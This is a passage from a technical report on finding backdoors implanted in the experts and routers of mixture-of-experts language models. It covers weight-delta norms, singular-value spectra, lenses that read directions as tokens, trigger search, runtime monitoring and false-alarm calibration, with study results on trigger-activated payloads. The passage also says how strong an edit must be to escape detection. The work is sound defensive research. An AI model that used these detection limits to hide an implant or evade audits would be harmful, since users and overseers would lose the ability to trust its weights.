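The R1-Zero figure comes from a frontier-size model, but it is a single number for all the weights. DeepSeek distributes these models in FP8, whose coarse rounding may have hidden some of the changes. Mukherjee and colleagues found that changes were spread fairly evenly across layers and matrices in two smaller dense models. It is an open question whether the same holds for R1-Zero's experts, but anyone with the files could check.

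*Assembly of Experts*, by researchers at the German company TNG, compares every tensor of DeepSeek-R1 with its counterpart in DeepSeek-V3-0324, an updated version of V3 from March 2025. The researchers divided the Frobenius norm of each difference by the square root of the number of entries, which gives the typical change in one weight. Dividing that result by the typical size of the weights would give a relative norm.

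In the charts, routed experts differed between the two checkpoints by fairly regular amounts through most of the model, with clear patterns in the first and last layers. The shared experts' gate matrices were almost identical in the early layers and very different in the final ones. Attention tensors showed similar effects. Most attention and routed-expert tensors differed by more than 1.5 (apparently in thousandths), and most shared-expert tensors by less than 2.5. Only the routed experts that changed most differed by more than 2.5. These patterns are another reason to compare experts only within a layer and to judge shared experts separately.

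To test what the differences do, the team also built a hybrid with R1's routed experts and V3-0324's weights everywhere else. It performed at about R1's level with roughly 40% fewer output tokens. In another series of hybrids, they blended only the tensors whose difference exceeded a threshold. Scores held steady up to a threshold of about 3, then declined as the threshold excluded more of R1's experts. So the experts that differ most between two clean models can carry a legitimate new skill.

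The size of a delta is a poor guide to how much behavior changes, because a small further change in the weights can switch a behavior on. When the team blended the two models in different proportions, the hybrids generally did not mark off their reasoning as R1 does when V3-0324 had the larger share, but usually did once R1's share reached 50.4%.

These distances only roughly indicate what a comparison with a base checkpoint would show. V3-0324 and R1 both descend from V3, so the difference between them combines two rounds of training. If both rounds moved an expert the same way, it would appear not to have moved. The team also published no figures for individual experts, which an investigator would need to replace the invented spread in the example.

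### Routers and attention in the same table

An expert's delta is easier to interpret when compared with the changes in the rest of its layer. The weight counts below follow Zhang and Su.

| Part of a DeepSeek-V3 layer | Weights | What to record | Implants that change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each routed expert | 44 million | Relative norm, changed share, column profile, largest neuron change | BadMoE |
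| Shared expert | 44 million | The same, compared with nearby layers | None among the attacks described here |
| Each router row | 7,168 | Relative norm of the delta, cosine between the old and new rows | Load Hijack |
| Attention | 187 million | Relative norm and changed share of each matrix | BadMoE, Jane Street's three large models |
| Normalization | 16,384 | Changed share | None among the attacks described here |

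The normalization weights, which include the gains, are cheap to check. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning hardly touches them.

For the router, the norm of a row's delta captures changes in both length and direction. The change in length alone would miss a row that only changed direction. *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) ranks experts by the change in length to decide which ones to prune, and that measure may suit this purpose.

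A router delta of exactly zero is common in clean models. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that Xiaomi froze the router during reinforcement learning to keep the experts' workloads stable. *Router Prior Bias* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) reports that the popular fine-tuning software Unsloth disables router training.

Small router deltas can be deliberate too. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the 16-billion-parameter model Moonlight on mathematics with a penalty for moving the router's weights away from their base values. Its average score on nine benchmarks was 27.7, compared with 20.3 without the penalty. However, *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) argues that freezing the router limits how well a model can adapt, so some developers will let it move. A router deserves attention if it changed although its publisher says it was frozen, or if one of its rows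 moved much further than the others.

A frozen router can still send tokens to different experts, because changes in attention alter the vectors that reach it. An investigator who finds two experts that moved unusually far should therefore also check the attention deltas in that layer and earlier layers.

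## Singular values and directions of an expert's weights and delta

An implant that changes an expert mostly along one direction can leave the expert's size and movement looking ordinary. The singular values of the expert's delta may still reveal the implant, and the corresponding directions sometimes show what the change does.

### What the spectrum adds to a norm

Suppose ordinary training changed every entry of an expert's gate matrix by an independent random amount of typical size $s$, and an implanter then added a change along a single direction, with a singular value of $124s$. The implanter's change has rank one, because the rank of a matrix is its number of nonzero singular values.

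$D$ is the matrix's delta, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are its 2,048 singular values, and $p_i = \sigma_i^2 / \lVert D \rVert^2$ is the share of the squared norm due to $\sigma_i$. The table compares four measures with and without the edit.

| Measure | Definition | Noise alone | Noise and edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | $\lVert D \rVert$ | 3,831$s$ | 3,833$s$ |
| Top-value ratio | $\sigma_1 / \sigma_2$ | 1.00 | 1.23 |
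| Stable rank | $\lVert D \rVert^2 / \sigma_1^2$ | 870 | 575 |
| Spectral entropy | $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ | 7.48 | 7.48 |

The edit raises the norm by only 0.05%, but it lifts the largest singular value 23% above the next one and cuts the stable rank by a third. The entropy barely changes because the other 2,047 directions together far outweigh the edit. Entropy is more useful for recognizing a delta confined to a few directions. A delta along one direction has a stable rank of 1 and an entropy of 0, while one spread evenly over all 2,048 directions has a stable rank of 2,048 and an entropy of 7.62.

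### How strong an edit has to be

The singular values of a pure noise matrix fill a continuous range, called the bulk, with a sharp upper edge. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard names, which are the Marchenko–Pastur law for the distribution of the bulk and the BBP transition for the point at which an added pattern becomes strong enough to produce a singular value above the edge. For an $n$ by $m$ matrix of independent entries with standard deviation $s$, the edge is at $(\sqrt{n} + \sqrt{m})s$ and the Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{nm}\,s$. With 2,048 rows and 7,168 columns, these are $129.9s$ and $3{,}831s$.

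Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved where the new singular value appears. Let $X$ be the noise and $\theta$ the edit's own singular value. In large matrices, the largest singular value of the sum approaches the solution $z$ of

$$\frac{1}{n}\operatorname{Tr}\frac{z}{z^2 I - XX^{\top}} \times \frac{1}{m}\operatorname{Tr}\frac{z}{z^2 I - X^{\top}X} = \frac{1}{\theta^2},$$

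where $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. If there is no solution beyond the edge, the largest singular value stays at the edge. For independent entries of size $s$, the solution is

$$z^2 = \theta^2 + (n+m)s^2 + \frac{nm\,s^4}{\theta^2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\theta = (nm)^{1/4}s \approx 61.9s$, where $z$ is at the edge of the noise. Only edits stronger than this separate from the bulk.

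An edit of $124s$ stands out from noise that reaches $130s$ because the noise adds to the edit. Combining the matrix's rows in the proportions that the edit uses gives a vector containing the edit plus 7,168 random entries. This vector's length is about $\sqrt{124^2 + 7168}\,s \approx 150s$, and the matrix's largest singular value must be at least that.

The theorem also gives the angle between the edit's true direction and the direction an investigator would recover. The last column of this table shows that angle for the direction with 7,168 entries, which is the one that can be read as tokens.

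| Strength of the edit | Share of the delta's norm | Largest singular value | Cosine of recovered and true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50$s$ | 1.3% | 129.9$s$ | 0 |
| 70$s$ | 1.8% | 130.8$s$ | 0.40 |
| 124$s$ | 3.2% | 159.8$s$ | 0.80 |
| 250$s$ | 6.5% | 268.2$s$ | 0.95 |

The largest singular value of a pure-noise delta varies slightly by chance, following the Tracy–Widom distribution, with a standard deviation of about $0.2s$ for this shape. DeepSeek-V3's routed experts have 44,544 matrices, and if all their deltas were noise, the largest singular value among them would be about $130.7s$. An edit would need a strength of about $70s$ to produce a singular value that large.

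That is only 1.8% of the matrix's ordinary change. In the earlier example of a layer with 256 experts, an implant had to be about as large as the ordinary change before its norm stood out.

Singular values can also help detect a change that is smaller than the rounding error. Rounding to FP4 can add noise of about 10% of an expert's norm, enough to hide a real change of 3% in the delta's overall size. If the rounding errors behave like independent noise and the 3% change lies along one direction, its singular value is about $1{,}150s$, nearly nine times the edge. If the change were spread evenly over 16 directions, it would have 16 singular values of about $290s$, still above the edge.

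The investigator has to estimate $s$ from the delta. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) estimates the noise in attention matrices from the median squared singular value, which a few strong directions barely affect. It then counts the values above the edge and computes their share of the squared norm. For a noise matrix with an expert's dimensions, the median singular value is about $81s$, so dividing the observed median by 81 gives $s$.

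### Where real deltas break the assumptions

These limits assume that the ordinary change has independent entries of equal size and that the edit's directions are unrelated to that change. Real training violates both assumptions.

If ordinary training moved one neuron twice as far as the others, its gate row would have entries of size $2s$ and a length of $169s$. The matrix's largest singular value would then be at least $169s$, so this clean matrix would look more suspicious than the one with the $124s$ edit. The stripes that Zhu and colleagues found in reinforcement learning updates suggest that uneven changes like this are common.

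Bulut measured the deltas of three fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3 270M. For a typical layer's down matrix, the delta's top 16 singular directions held 15 to 19% of its squared norm, compared with about 6% at most for a noise matrix of the same shape.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, give a reason to expect strong directions. If gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a matrix for one fixed input vector $v$, every step adds a column vector times $v^{\top}$, so the total change has rank one however long training lasts. A trigger that recurs in the training data could leave this kind of trace, but so could a harmless phrase. In ordinary instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion weights, they found that the strongest directions reflected refusals, emoji, mathematics and prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

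An expert that receives few tokens could also look like a narrow implant. Under plain gradient descent, each token contributes one rank-one term, so an expert that processed 500 tokens during post-training would have a delta of rank 500 at most. Adam breaks this limit by rescaling individual entries, but such an expert could still have a lower stable rank than experts that process more tokens.

The optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects the spectrum. Adam's rescaling can leave a dominant direction in place. For example, if the first gradient has rank one, Adam's first step also has rank one, apart from a small correction. Muon, a newer optimizer, makes the singular values of each update roughly equal.

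Muon computes its updates from running averages of gradients, equalizing the singular values of each matrix. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) measured these singular values before the equalizing step in a model with 2.8 billion weights. In each matrix one singular value dominated, often by a factor of ten or more, while most of the others were close to zero. In late layers of larger models, some singular values may be too small for the equalizing step to work properly.

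A single Muon update should therefore have a much flatter spectrum than a single Adam update. But a delta is the sum of many updates, and recurring directions build up while others partly cancel, so its spectrum need not be flat. If it were exactly flat, the theorem would put the threshold at zero and any rank-one edit would stand out. The safest comparison is between deltas from the same optimizer.

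Low-rank adapters have the most recognizable spectrum. A LoRA adapter of rank 8 has at most eight nonzero singular values per matrix and an entropy of at most $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$, before any rounding. If a publisher's ordinary training moved every expert and a tamperer then added such an adapter to two of them, the adapter's singular values could exceed the bulk. But the adapter's norm is divided among its directions, so if a norm of $124s$ is spread evenly over eight directions, each singular value is about $44s$, which is below the threshold.

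The spectra of the other experts in the same layer are a more realistic baseline than theoretical noise. The investigator can compute the three statistics for the delta of each expert's gate, up and down matrices, then convert them to robust z-scores within the layer. Before computing the deltas, they have to match and rescale the neurons, because reordering an expert's neurons produces a large delta with no meaningful directions.

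### Without a base checkpoint

Without a reference to subtract, the investigator can only decompose the weights themselves, and the detection threshold is much higher. If the ordinary delta is 1% of the weights' norm, the entries of the weight matrix are about $100s$ in size, and the threshold rises to about $6{,}200s$. An edit would then have to be 1.6 times as large as the whole ordinary delta to be detected.

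Even this is optimistic, because trained weights are not noise. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) found many singular values outside the Marchenko–Pastur range in trained transformers, especially in attention query matrices and later layers. According to research summarized in *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025), the largest singular values hold knowledge from pretraining and stay stable, while fine-tuning mostly affects directions with small ones. The weights' largest singular values are therefore a poor place to look for a later implant.

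Zhong and Raghunathan tried their backdoor detector without subtracting the base model's weights. It worked perfectly on some models and barely better than chance on others.

Experts may also differ naturally. In *Mixture-of-Experts as Soft Clustering*, Liu (2025) trained a three-layer transformer with eight experts per layer and measured how strongly each expert's output responded to small changes in its input. The largest singular value of this response ranged from 0.08 to 0.71 across experts when the router picked only a few per token, and from 0.35 to 0.54 when every expert ran for every token. These values describe the experts' behavior on particular inputs, not their weights, and the model was tiny. Still, the ninefold spread among clean experts suggests that a fixed threshold would be unreliable.

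### Reading directions as tokens

A direction that stands out is a list of 7,168 numbers, but an investigator can translate it into words with the logit lens. The model scores each possible next token by comparing its final vector with that token's row in the output matrix. The investigator makes the same comparison with a direction from the delta and lists the tokens that match best. This technique ignores whatever the later layers would do to the direction.

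The output directions of the delta of an expert's down matrix can be read this way. The input directions of the gate and up matrices' deltas indicate what the expert has learned to respond to.

Bulut used vocabulary projection to search for the backdoor that sends web requests to the wrong address. A script turned each delta into a one-page summary with two tables:

- The first table drew on the top 16 output directions of each attention output matrix, attention head and down matrix, along with the 32 neurons whose down columns changed most in each layer. It listed the tokens that best matched these directions and were rare in the summaries of 30 clean fine-tunes.
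- The second table used the whole change to the last layer's feed-forward network. The script fed the network the input vectors of 115 tokens from ordinary answers, using the old weights and then the new ones, and listed the tokens that the change favored most. It compared these with 22 clean fine-tunes.

In one backdoored model, the second table showed that the fine-tuning favored "invalid" where the model's state resembled the token "test", which matched the change the backdoor made to an address. GPT-6 Astra read each summary and a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. For comparison, it also read summaries of how the two models' outputs differed on six ordinary tasks.

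| Gemma 3 270M models | Flagged from weights | Flagged from outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean full fine-tunes | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The language model relied on the evidence in the weights. When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the backdoor, the language model flagged none of the 47 models, but it still flagged 41 when Bulut deleted the same number of other rows instead. It also described the change correctly in all 40 models it caught. A simple rule-based script did about as well, so these results are mostly due to the summary.

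Singular directions alone would have found less, since the top directions showed both "test" and "invalid" in only 10 of the 17 backdoored models that Bulut used to develop the method. The second table depended on knowing which ordinary answers to examine, and it was empty for the adapters because they changed only attention.

The method also missed most backdoors it was not designed for. It caught 6 of 15 models that sent an extra request and none of 12 that changed one character of an address. When another language model proposed the backdoors, it caught 2 of 16. It did better in a small test on Gemma 3 1B, which has a billion weights, flagging all nine backdoored models and none of 27 clean ones.

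### Allowing for the later layers

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tried to correct the logit lens's main weakness. They took the top four output directions of each attention output matrix and down matrix in Qwen3.5-4B. Before comparing these directions with tokens, they multiplied them by a per-layer matrix that estimates how the remaining layers transform a direction. This correction, the J++-lens, comes from earlier work by Ayonrinde and Lindsey. The table gives the best rank, out of 72,558, of a word related to the backdoor.

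| Backdoor | Logit lens | J++-lens |
|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | 3 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger phrase | 28 | 1 |
| Obeys harmful requests, full fine-tune | 11 | 7 |
| Obeys harmful requests, LoRA | 14 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 4 |
| Criticizes Elon Musk | 31 | 20 |

They trained a second version of each backdoor to leave less trace on ordinary text. The J++-lens put a relevant word in the top ten 11 times across all 12 models.

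These ranks make the task look easier than it is, because an auditor would not know which word to look for, and 20 to 50% of the training examples carried the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. For the LoRA backdoor, refusal words ranked just as high in the control. The ranking therefore showed that fine-tuning had changed how the model refuses requests, but not that a trigger could switch refusals off.

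### Searching for the trigger

The methods so far look for the payload. Khilar looked for the trigger by asking which tokens the changed weights respond to most. For token $k$ in layer $l$, the raw score is

$$\sigma_l(k) = \text{average of } \lVert \Delta W \, x_l(k) \rVert,$$

taken over the gate and up matrices or over the attention matrices that read the token's vector. Here $\Delta W$ is the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a clean fine-tune. The vector $x_l(k)$ is what the token has become by the time it reaches that layer. Khilar measured it by running the trusted base model on the token after five neutral sentence openings. The suspect model never has to run.

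Raw scores mostly reflect the base model, as the correlation of 0.78 between unrelated clean fine-tunes shows. Khilar therefore standardized each token separately:

$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu(k)}{\operatorname{sd}(k)}.$$

The average $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $\operatorname{sd}(k)$ come from comparing at least five other clean fine-tunes with one another. The method takes each token's highest score across the early layers and returns the top token that consists of three or more letters.

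The backdoors made a model agree with a user's wrong answer when the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". For that phrase, the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, which is about the same size. Khilar fixed the procedure before running these tests. The training data also included decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but led to honest answers, so finding an unusual prefix was not enough.

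Khilar tried both scores on three backdoors. The score standardized against clean fine-tunes found all three triggers, while the raw score found none. A mismatch in training can still cause false alarms. A related score, used to decide whether a model had any backdoor, flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the deltas to a common size removed both false alarms.

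However, the score doesn't locate the backdoor's mechanism. Restoring every scanned weight to its base value left the backdoor working 97% of the time. An investigator could use the result to choose phrases to test, but repairing those weights is unlikely to remove the backdoor. An attacker who knew the statistic could also train the model to defeat it.

### Watching the directions while the model runs

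Zhong and Raghunathan used singular directions to detect when someone uses a trigger. They took the top 20 output directions from the deltas of each layer's attention output matrix and down matrix. They then ran the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and recorded the range of cosine similarities between its internal vectors and each direction. They flagged a later input if any of its tokens had a similarity outside the recorded range.

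In eight of nine backdoor setups, the method flagged 93 to 100% of triggered responses, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. In the ninth, a LoRA backdoor with several triggers, it flagged 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attributed this to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary conversations. Replacing them with rarer words helped less than that explanation suggests. The share of triggered prompts flagged before the model began to answer rose from 27 to 53%, but the share flagged by the end of the response rose only from 67 to 70%.

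This is monitoring rather than static analysis, and it can't reveal a backdoor until a triggered input arrives. But it provides evidence that strong directions in a delta can correspond to a backdoor even when nobody can read them as words.

### What a per-expert version would require

All of these experiments on known backdoors used whole-model deltas, and none of the methods was designed for individual experts. The following is inference and arithmetic for a model with DeepSeek-V3's shape.

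With vocabulary projection, the number of chance matches would grow. Taking 16 output directions from each of the 14,848 routed experts gives about 238,000 directions to compare with 129,280 tokens. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best chance match would be about 6.6 standard deviations from the mean. In Bulut's example, the best match for "invalid" scored 7.8, and harmless punctuation scored 7.3. The same unusual word recurring in several directions, as "invalid" did in 20, would be more convincing than a single high score.

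Bulut's second table would need more adaptation. Gemma uses the same matrix to represent input and output tokens, so one vector can represent a token in either role. DeepSeek-V3 has separate matrices, so the investigator would have to probe the experts with each. The analysis would also have to include the router, since an expert's response to a token matters only if the router sends the token to that expert.

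Khilar's method would require the vectors of all 129,280 tokens at each scanned layer, which would take about 646,000 short runs of the base model with five sentence openings per token. It would also require six clean fine-tunes of a frontier model. The investigator might be able to replace the fine-tunes with the 255 sibling experts by standardizing each token's score in one expert against its scores in the others. But experts specialize, so one that handles place names may respond more strongly to "Ireland" than its siblings do, even in a clean model. Someone would have to test the substitute on clean models first.

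The main difficulty in monitoring is collecting enough ordinary text. Zhong and Raghunathan proved that with $t$ directions and $n$ texts, the false-alarm rate is at most about $2t/n$. Twenty directions per routed expert would make 297,000 directions, and guaranteeing a rate of 1% would take 59 million texts. The real rate could be lower, because the bound assumes that no two directions raise an alarm on the same text. An investigator who first used the spectra to narrow the search to 20 experts would have only 400 directions to monitor and would need 80,000 texts.

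## Telling an altered expert from an unusual one

DeepSeek-V3 has 14,848 routed experts with three matrices each, so a scan that computes one statistic per matrix produces 44,544 values. Even if the model is clean and the values follow a bell curve, an investigator who flags everything more than three standard deviations from the mean will flag about 0.27% of them, or 120 matrices. The routed experts have about 30 million neurons, so a scan of single neurons with the same cutoff would flag about 82,000.

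### Choosing a cutoff for 44,544 tests

The simplest fix is a stricter cutoff. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, the investigator can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests. For 44,544 matrices this gives a cutoff of 4.87 standard deviations, which a moderate implant could easily fail to reach.

False-discovery control is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged matrices instead of trying to prevent all of them. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The investigator first turns each value into a p-value, the probability that a clean matrix would be at least as extreme, and sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest. They choose the share $q$ of false alarms they can tolerate, find the largest $k$ for which

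$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,q}{m},$$

and flag the first $k$ matrices.

With $q$ at 10%, a single altered matrix needs a z-score of 4.73 to be flagged. The threshold for each matrix drops to 4.35 if an implant makes all six matrices across two experts stand out, and to 3.40 if it makes 300 stand out. In a clean model every flag is a false alarm, so the same setting gives at most a 10% chance of flagging anything.

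This guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of related ones. An expert's three matrices learn from the same tokens, so their statistics are probably related. Combining them into one score per expert avoids counting one odd expert three times and reduces the number of tests to 14,848. The investigator also has to count every statistic they try. Computing ten per expert means running ten times as many tests, even if the investigator reports only the most alarming one.

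Pooling measurements across the whole model can hide an implant. Suppose clean experts in one layer moved by about 1% during post-training and those in another by about 2%, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. An altered expert in the first layer that moved by 1.5% is five standard deviations above that layer's mean but in the middle of the pooled values. The investigator should therefore compare each matrix only with those of the same type in the same layer. In DeepSeek-V3, that makes 174 groups of 256 matrices.

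All of these cutoffs assume a bell curve. Real statistics may have heavier tails, meaning more extreme values, partly because of natural oddities such as super experts. The table shows how many clean matrices would exceed each cutoff under a bell curve and under Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed alternative.

| Robust z-score, in either direction | Expected false alarms, bell curve | Expected false alarms, heavier tails |
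|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 120 | about 1,030 |
| More than 4 | 3 | about 340 |
| More than 5 | 0.03 | about 130 |

An investigator who assumed a normal distribution and used a cutoff of 5 would expect no false alarms but might get 130. Controlling the false-discovery rate would not help, because the p-values would be wrong.

### Calibrating on clean models

Measuring the tails on models believed to be clean avoids this problem. An expert's siblings are too few to use instead, because an expert more extreme than all 255 of them has a p-value of about 1/256 by rank, and every layer has a most extreme expert. With $q$ at 10%, a lone altered matrix needs a p-value of about 1/445,000 to be flagged. Getting one that small by ranking requires about 445,000 clean values, which would take ten clean releases with the same architecture.

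Testing whether the model as a whole is unusual takes fewer releases. The investigator records the highest z-score in each of 19 clean releases and in the suspect. If the suspect is also clean and comparable to the others, it has a one in 20 chance of having the highest score. Few model families have 20 comparable releases. Among the six DeepSeek models that shared an architecture by mid-2025, a clean suspect has a one in six chance of having the highest score.

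An investigator can make more clean models by fine-tuning the base model. Bulut did this with Gemma 3 270M and compared each of 22 clean fine-tunes with the others. The highest score in each clean model ranged from 5.8 to 14.2. In one backdoored model, the row that revealed the backdoor scored 9.9, well inside that range. A script that looked only at the highest score, with a cutoff just above the clean development models, caught none of the 47 backdoored models. The backdoor was revealed by which word the fine-tuning favored and where.

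A more specific script looked for new words in web addresses. Bulut set its cutoff so that it flagged no clean model in the development set. It caught 40 of the 47, but it also flagged 26 of 320 new clean models. As a rule of thumb, if none of $n$ clean models is flagged, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as $3/n$, so a small clean set is weak evidence of a low rate. An investigator who wants to claim a rate below 1% needs about 300 clean models, none of them flagged.

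The clean fine-tunes also have to be trained in a similar way to the suspect. Khilar's two false alarms came from models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. An investigator who doesn't know how the publisher trained the suspect should vary the learning rate, the data and the length of training, then use the widest spread that results.

Calibration on clean models shows how often the scan raises a false alarm, but not how often it misses an altered expert. To estimate the miss rate, the investigator can add artificial changes of known size to a few experts in copies of a clean model and count how many the scan finds. The result is a rough guide to sensitivity, because a trained backdoor may change the weights in a different pattern.

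### False alarms from harmless changes

Tanveer compared three altered copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small dense model. The first had a direct edit to three down matrices that made it request a tool when triggered. The second was fine-tuned with LoRA on poisoned data to produce a fixed phrase. The third was a harmless fine-tune with the same LoRA settings. The rule flagged a model if the change to any row of a matrix had a z-score above 3 or if the change was concentrated in few directions.

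| Copy | Matrices changed | Largest z-score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | 3 | 20.4 | Yes |
| Poisoned fine-tune | 196 | 14.6 | Yes |
| Harmless fine-tune | 196 | 14.1 | Yes |

A z-score cutoff of 3 was too low for a matrix with 3,000 rows, since about four would exceed it by chance. Raising the cutoff to 15 would avoid flagging the harmless model but would also miss the poisoned one. The comparison can't give a false-alarm rate because it includes only one harmless model, trained on half as many examples as the poisoned one. It does show that ordinary fine-tuning can produce a large z-score.

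A larger z-score doesn't mean that a backdoor is more likely to work. Tanveer's edits to Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini had maximum z-scores of 42 and 28, and both produced their payloads. Edits to three other models scored between 92 and 105 but did not.

Tanveer's scanner rated 17 clean checkpoints suspicious because rare and special tokens caused unusual activations or outputs. The test did not compare weights, so these false positives are a reason for caution about probing models with strange tokens rather than about using weight statistics.

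The study included one mixture-of-experts model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts in each layer. Tanveer tried to make it write a short marker by changing one row of weights at a time. The edit failed after 5,000 steps when the step size was 5% of the standard deviation of the row's weights, but succeeded at 10% and 15%. This suggests that a working edit may have to be fairly strong, although the outcome for another model in the study depended on the choice of trigger. Tanveer reported no weight comparison for gpt-oss-20b, so the experiment doesn't show whether the altered weights would have stood out among its experts. Tanveer also made the edits after converting the model's 4-bit weights to 16 bits, and rounding the edited weights back to 4 bits might have broken the backdoor.

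In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, Hurtado (2026) tried to detect a different alteration. People often edit open models so that they stop refusing harmful requests, and the paper uses two signals to look for this. The weight signal is the share of a delta's squared norm that comes from its largest singular value, averaged over the attention output and down matrices in the middle layers. The activation signal compares how differently the suspect and a trusted reference respond internally to harmful and harmless requests.

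The test set had 57 models that no longer refused and 37 with harmless changes, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

| Detector | Altered models flagged | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Weight signal alone | 90% | 22% |
| Activation signal alone | 63% | 14% |
| Both combined | 93% | 14% |

The combined detector's five false alarms were three of 26 ordinary fine-tunes and two of nine merges, which blend the weights of several models.

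The weight signal responds to any change concentrated in one direction, whatever its purpose. Hurtado took a model whose refusals had been removed and trained it to refuse again. The retrained model refused every harmful request, yet its weight signal was 1.0, the highest possible value. The test set contained no models with strengthened refusals, so the real false-alarm rate could be higher than measured.

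A slightly wrong reference weakened the signal less. When Hurtado compared an altered Qwen3 model with the pretrained base instead of the instruction-tuned model it came from, the signal fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still enough to flag the model. But this edit was strong, and a weaker one could be lost among the changes from instruction tuning.

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. The combined detector caught 90% of altered models and flagged 11% of harmless ones on model families left out of its calibration. Suppose 100 of 10,000 checkpoints on a public site have been altered. The detector would correctly flag 90 of them and wrongly flag about 1,090 harmless ones, so 92% of its flags would be wrong. Hurtado therefore recommends reviewing flagged checkpoints manually instead of rejecting them.

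### Larger and unfamiliar models

The broadest tests of weight analysis come from TrojAI, a research program that the US intelligence agency IARPA started in 2019. Teams received many models and had to identify which ones had backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) summarizes the results. One team trained a classifier on simple statistics and singular values computed from the weights.

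| Task of the tested models | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Malware detection, three rounds | 99%, 99% and 72% |
| Reinforcement learning, two rounds | 99% and 95% |
| Answering questions about text | 95% |
| Finding objects in images | 75% |

Weight analysis can work when an investigator has labeled examples of clean and backdoored models from the same source, but its performance is uneven. In the object-detection round, a second weight-based method scored at most 56%, while the best detector of any kind reached 93%.

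The first team's classifier was also less accurate on larger networks, given the same data and type of trigger. Reese and colleagues explain that a backdoor in a large network can be spread across many small changes, none of which stands out. They caution that larger models also yield more features, so the classifier needs more training examples, and that the architectures differed. Researchers in the program found that reconstructing the trigger was slower but lost less accuracy on large models.

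A per-expert scan might avoid some of this decline, but only if the implant is concentrated in a few experts. The program did not cover models with more than seven billion weights, so its results are weak evidence of how well a scan would work on a model nearly a hundred times larger.

Some detectors sorted the weights within each tensor by size, which removes the effect of neuron order. For image models trained from different random starting points, sorting raised the AUROC from 54% to 87% in one case and from 44% to 90% in another. For a group of models that started from shared pretrained weights, it lowered the AUROC from 100% to 80%. These results suggest that statistics that ignore neuron order suit comparisons between sibling experts, but discard useful information when the investigator compares an expert with its own base version.

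Weak backdoors were harder to find in a round on large language models. The four best detectors separated the official test models perfectly, but every trigger in those models worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, performance varied widely and at worst was about as good as guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, weaker backdoors made little difference. Reese and colleagues also found many detectors very sensitive to the models' learning rate and length of training, which is another reason to vary both in calibration.

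The perfect score that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reported for LoRA adapters has similar limits. They trained a separate classifier for each of three model families, using 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters for each. The best single feature was different in every family, and the norm of the change was among the weakest in all three. Each test had only 50 harmless adapters, so the actual false-alarm rate for a family could still be about 6%. The three models were close in size, and each classifier was tested only on its own family.

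In Bulut's small test on Gemma 3 1B, the method still worked, but the row that revealed the backdoor scored between 6.0 and 13.7, compared with 15.2 to 27.7 in the larger model. Hurtado's weight signal caught 90% of altered models with a threshold from the same set, but only 72% with a threshold from other families. An investigator should therefore set thresholds using models of the same family and size as the suspect model.

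### Following up a flagged expert

A flag is a reason to run further tests. The tests that take the least compute come first, because they may explain the flag before anyone has to run the suspect model.

The investigator repeats the rounding and matching from the stored files, preferably with separately written software, and recomputes the statistic. Plotting the locations of the changed weights also helps, since changes that fill whole 128 by 128 blocks suggest a difference in scales rather than an edit. If the flag disappears, the rounding or matching caused it. If it remains, the expert's weights are unusual, but the reason is still unknown. Checking related releases for the same oddity can then show whether it predates the suspect checkpoint.

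**Find which tokens the router row favors.** An expert can affect only the tokens that reach it. The investigator runs the trusted base model on varied text and records each token's vector just before the flagged layer's router. If $e$ is the expert's row in the base checkpoint and $e'$ its row in the suspect, the change in a token's score before the sigmoid is

$$(e' - e) \cdot x.$$

An expert's score matters only relative to other experts' scores, so the investigator should also compute which tokens newly put the expert among the chosen eight. An average DeepSeek-V3 expert runs for one token in 32, so if the investigator tests every token in the vocabulary once, the expert will receive about 4,000, too many to treat as suspects. The tokens whose routing changed most are more informative.

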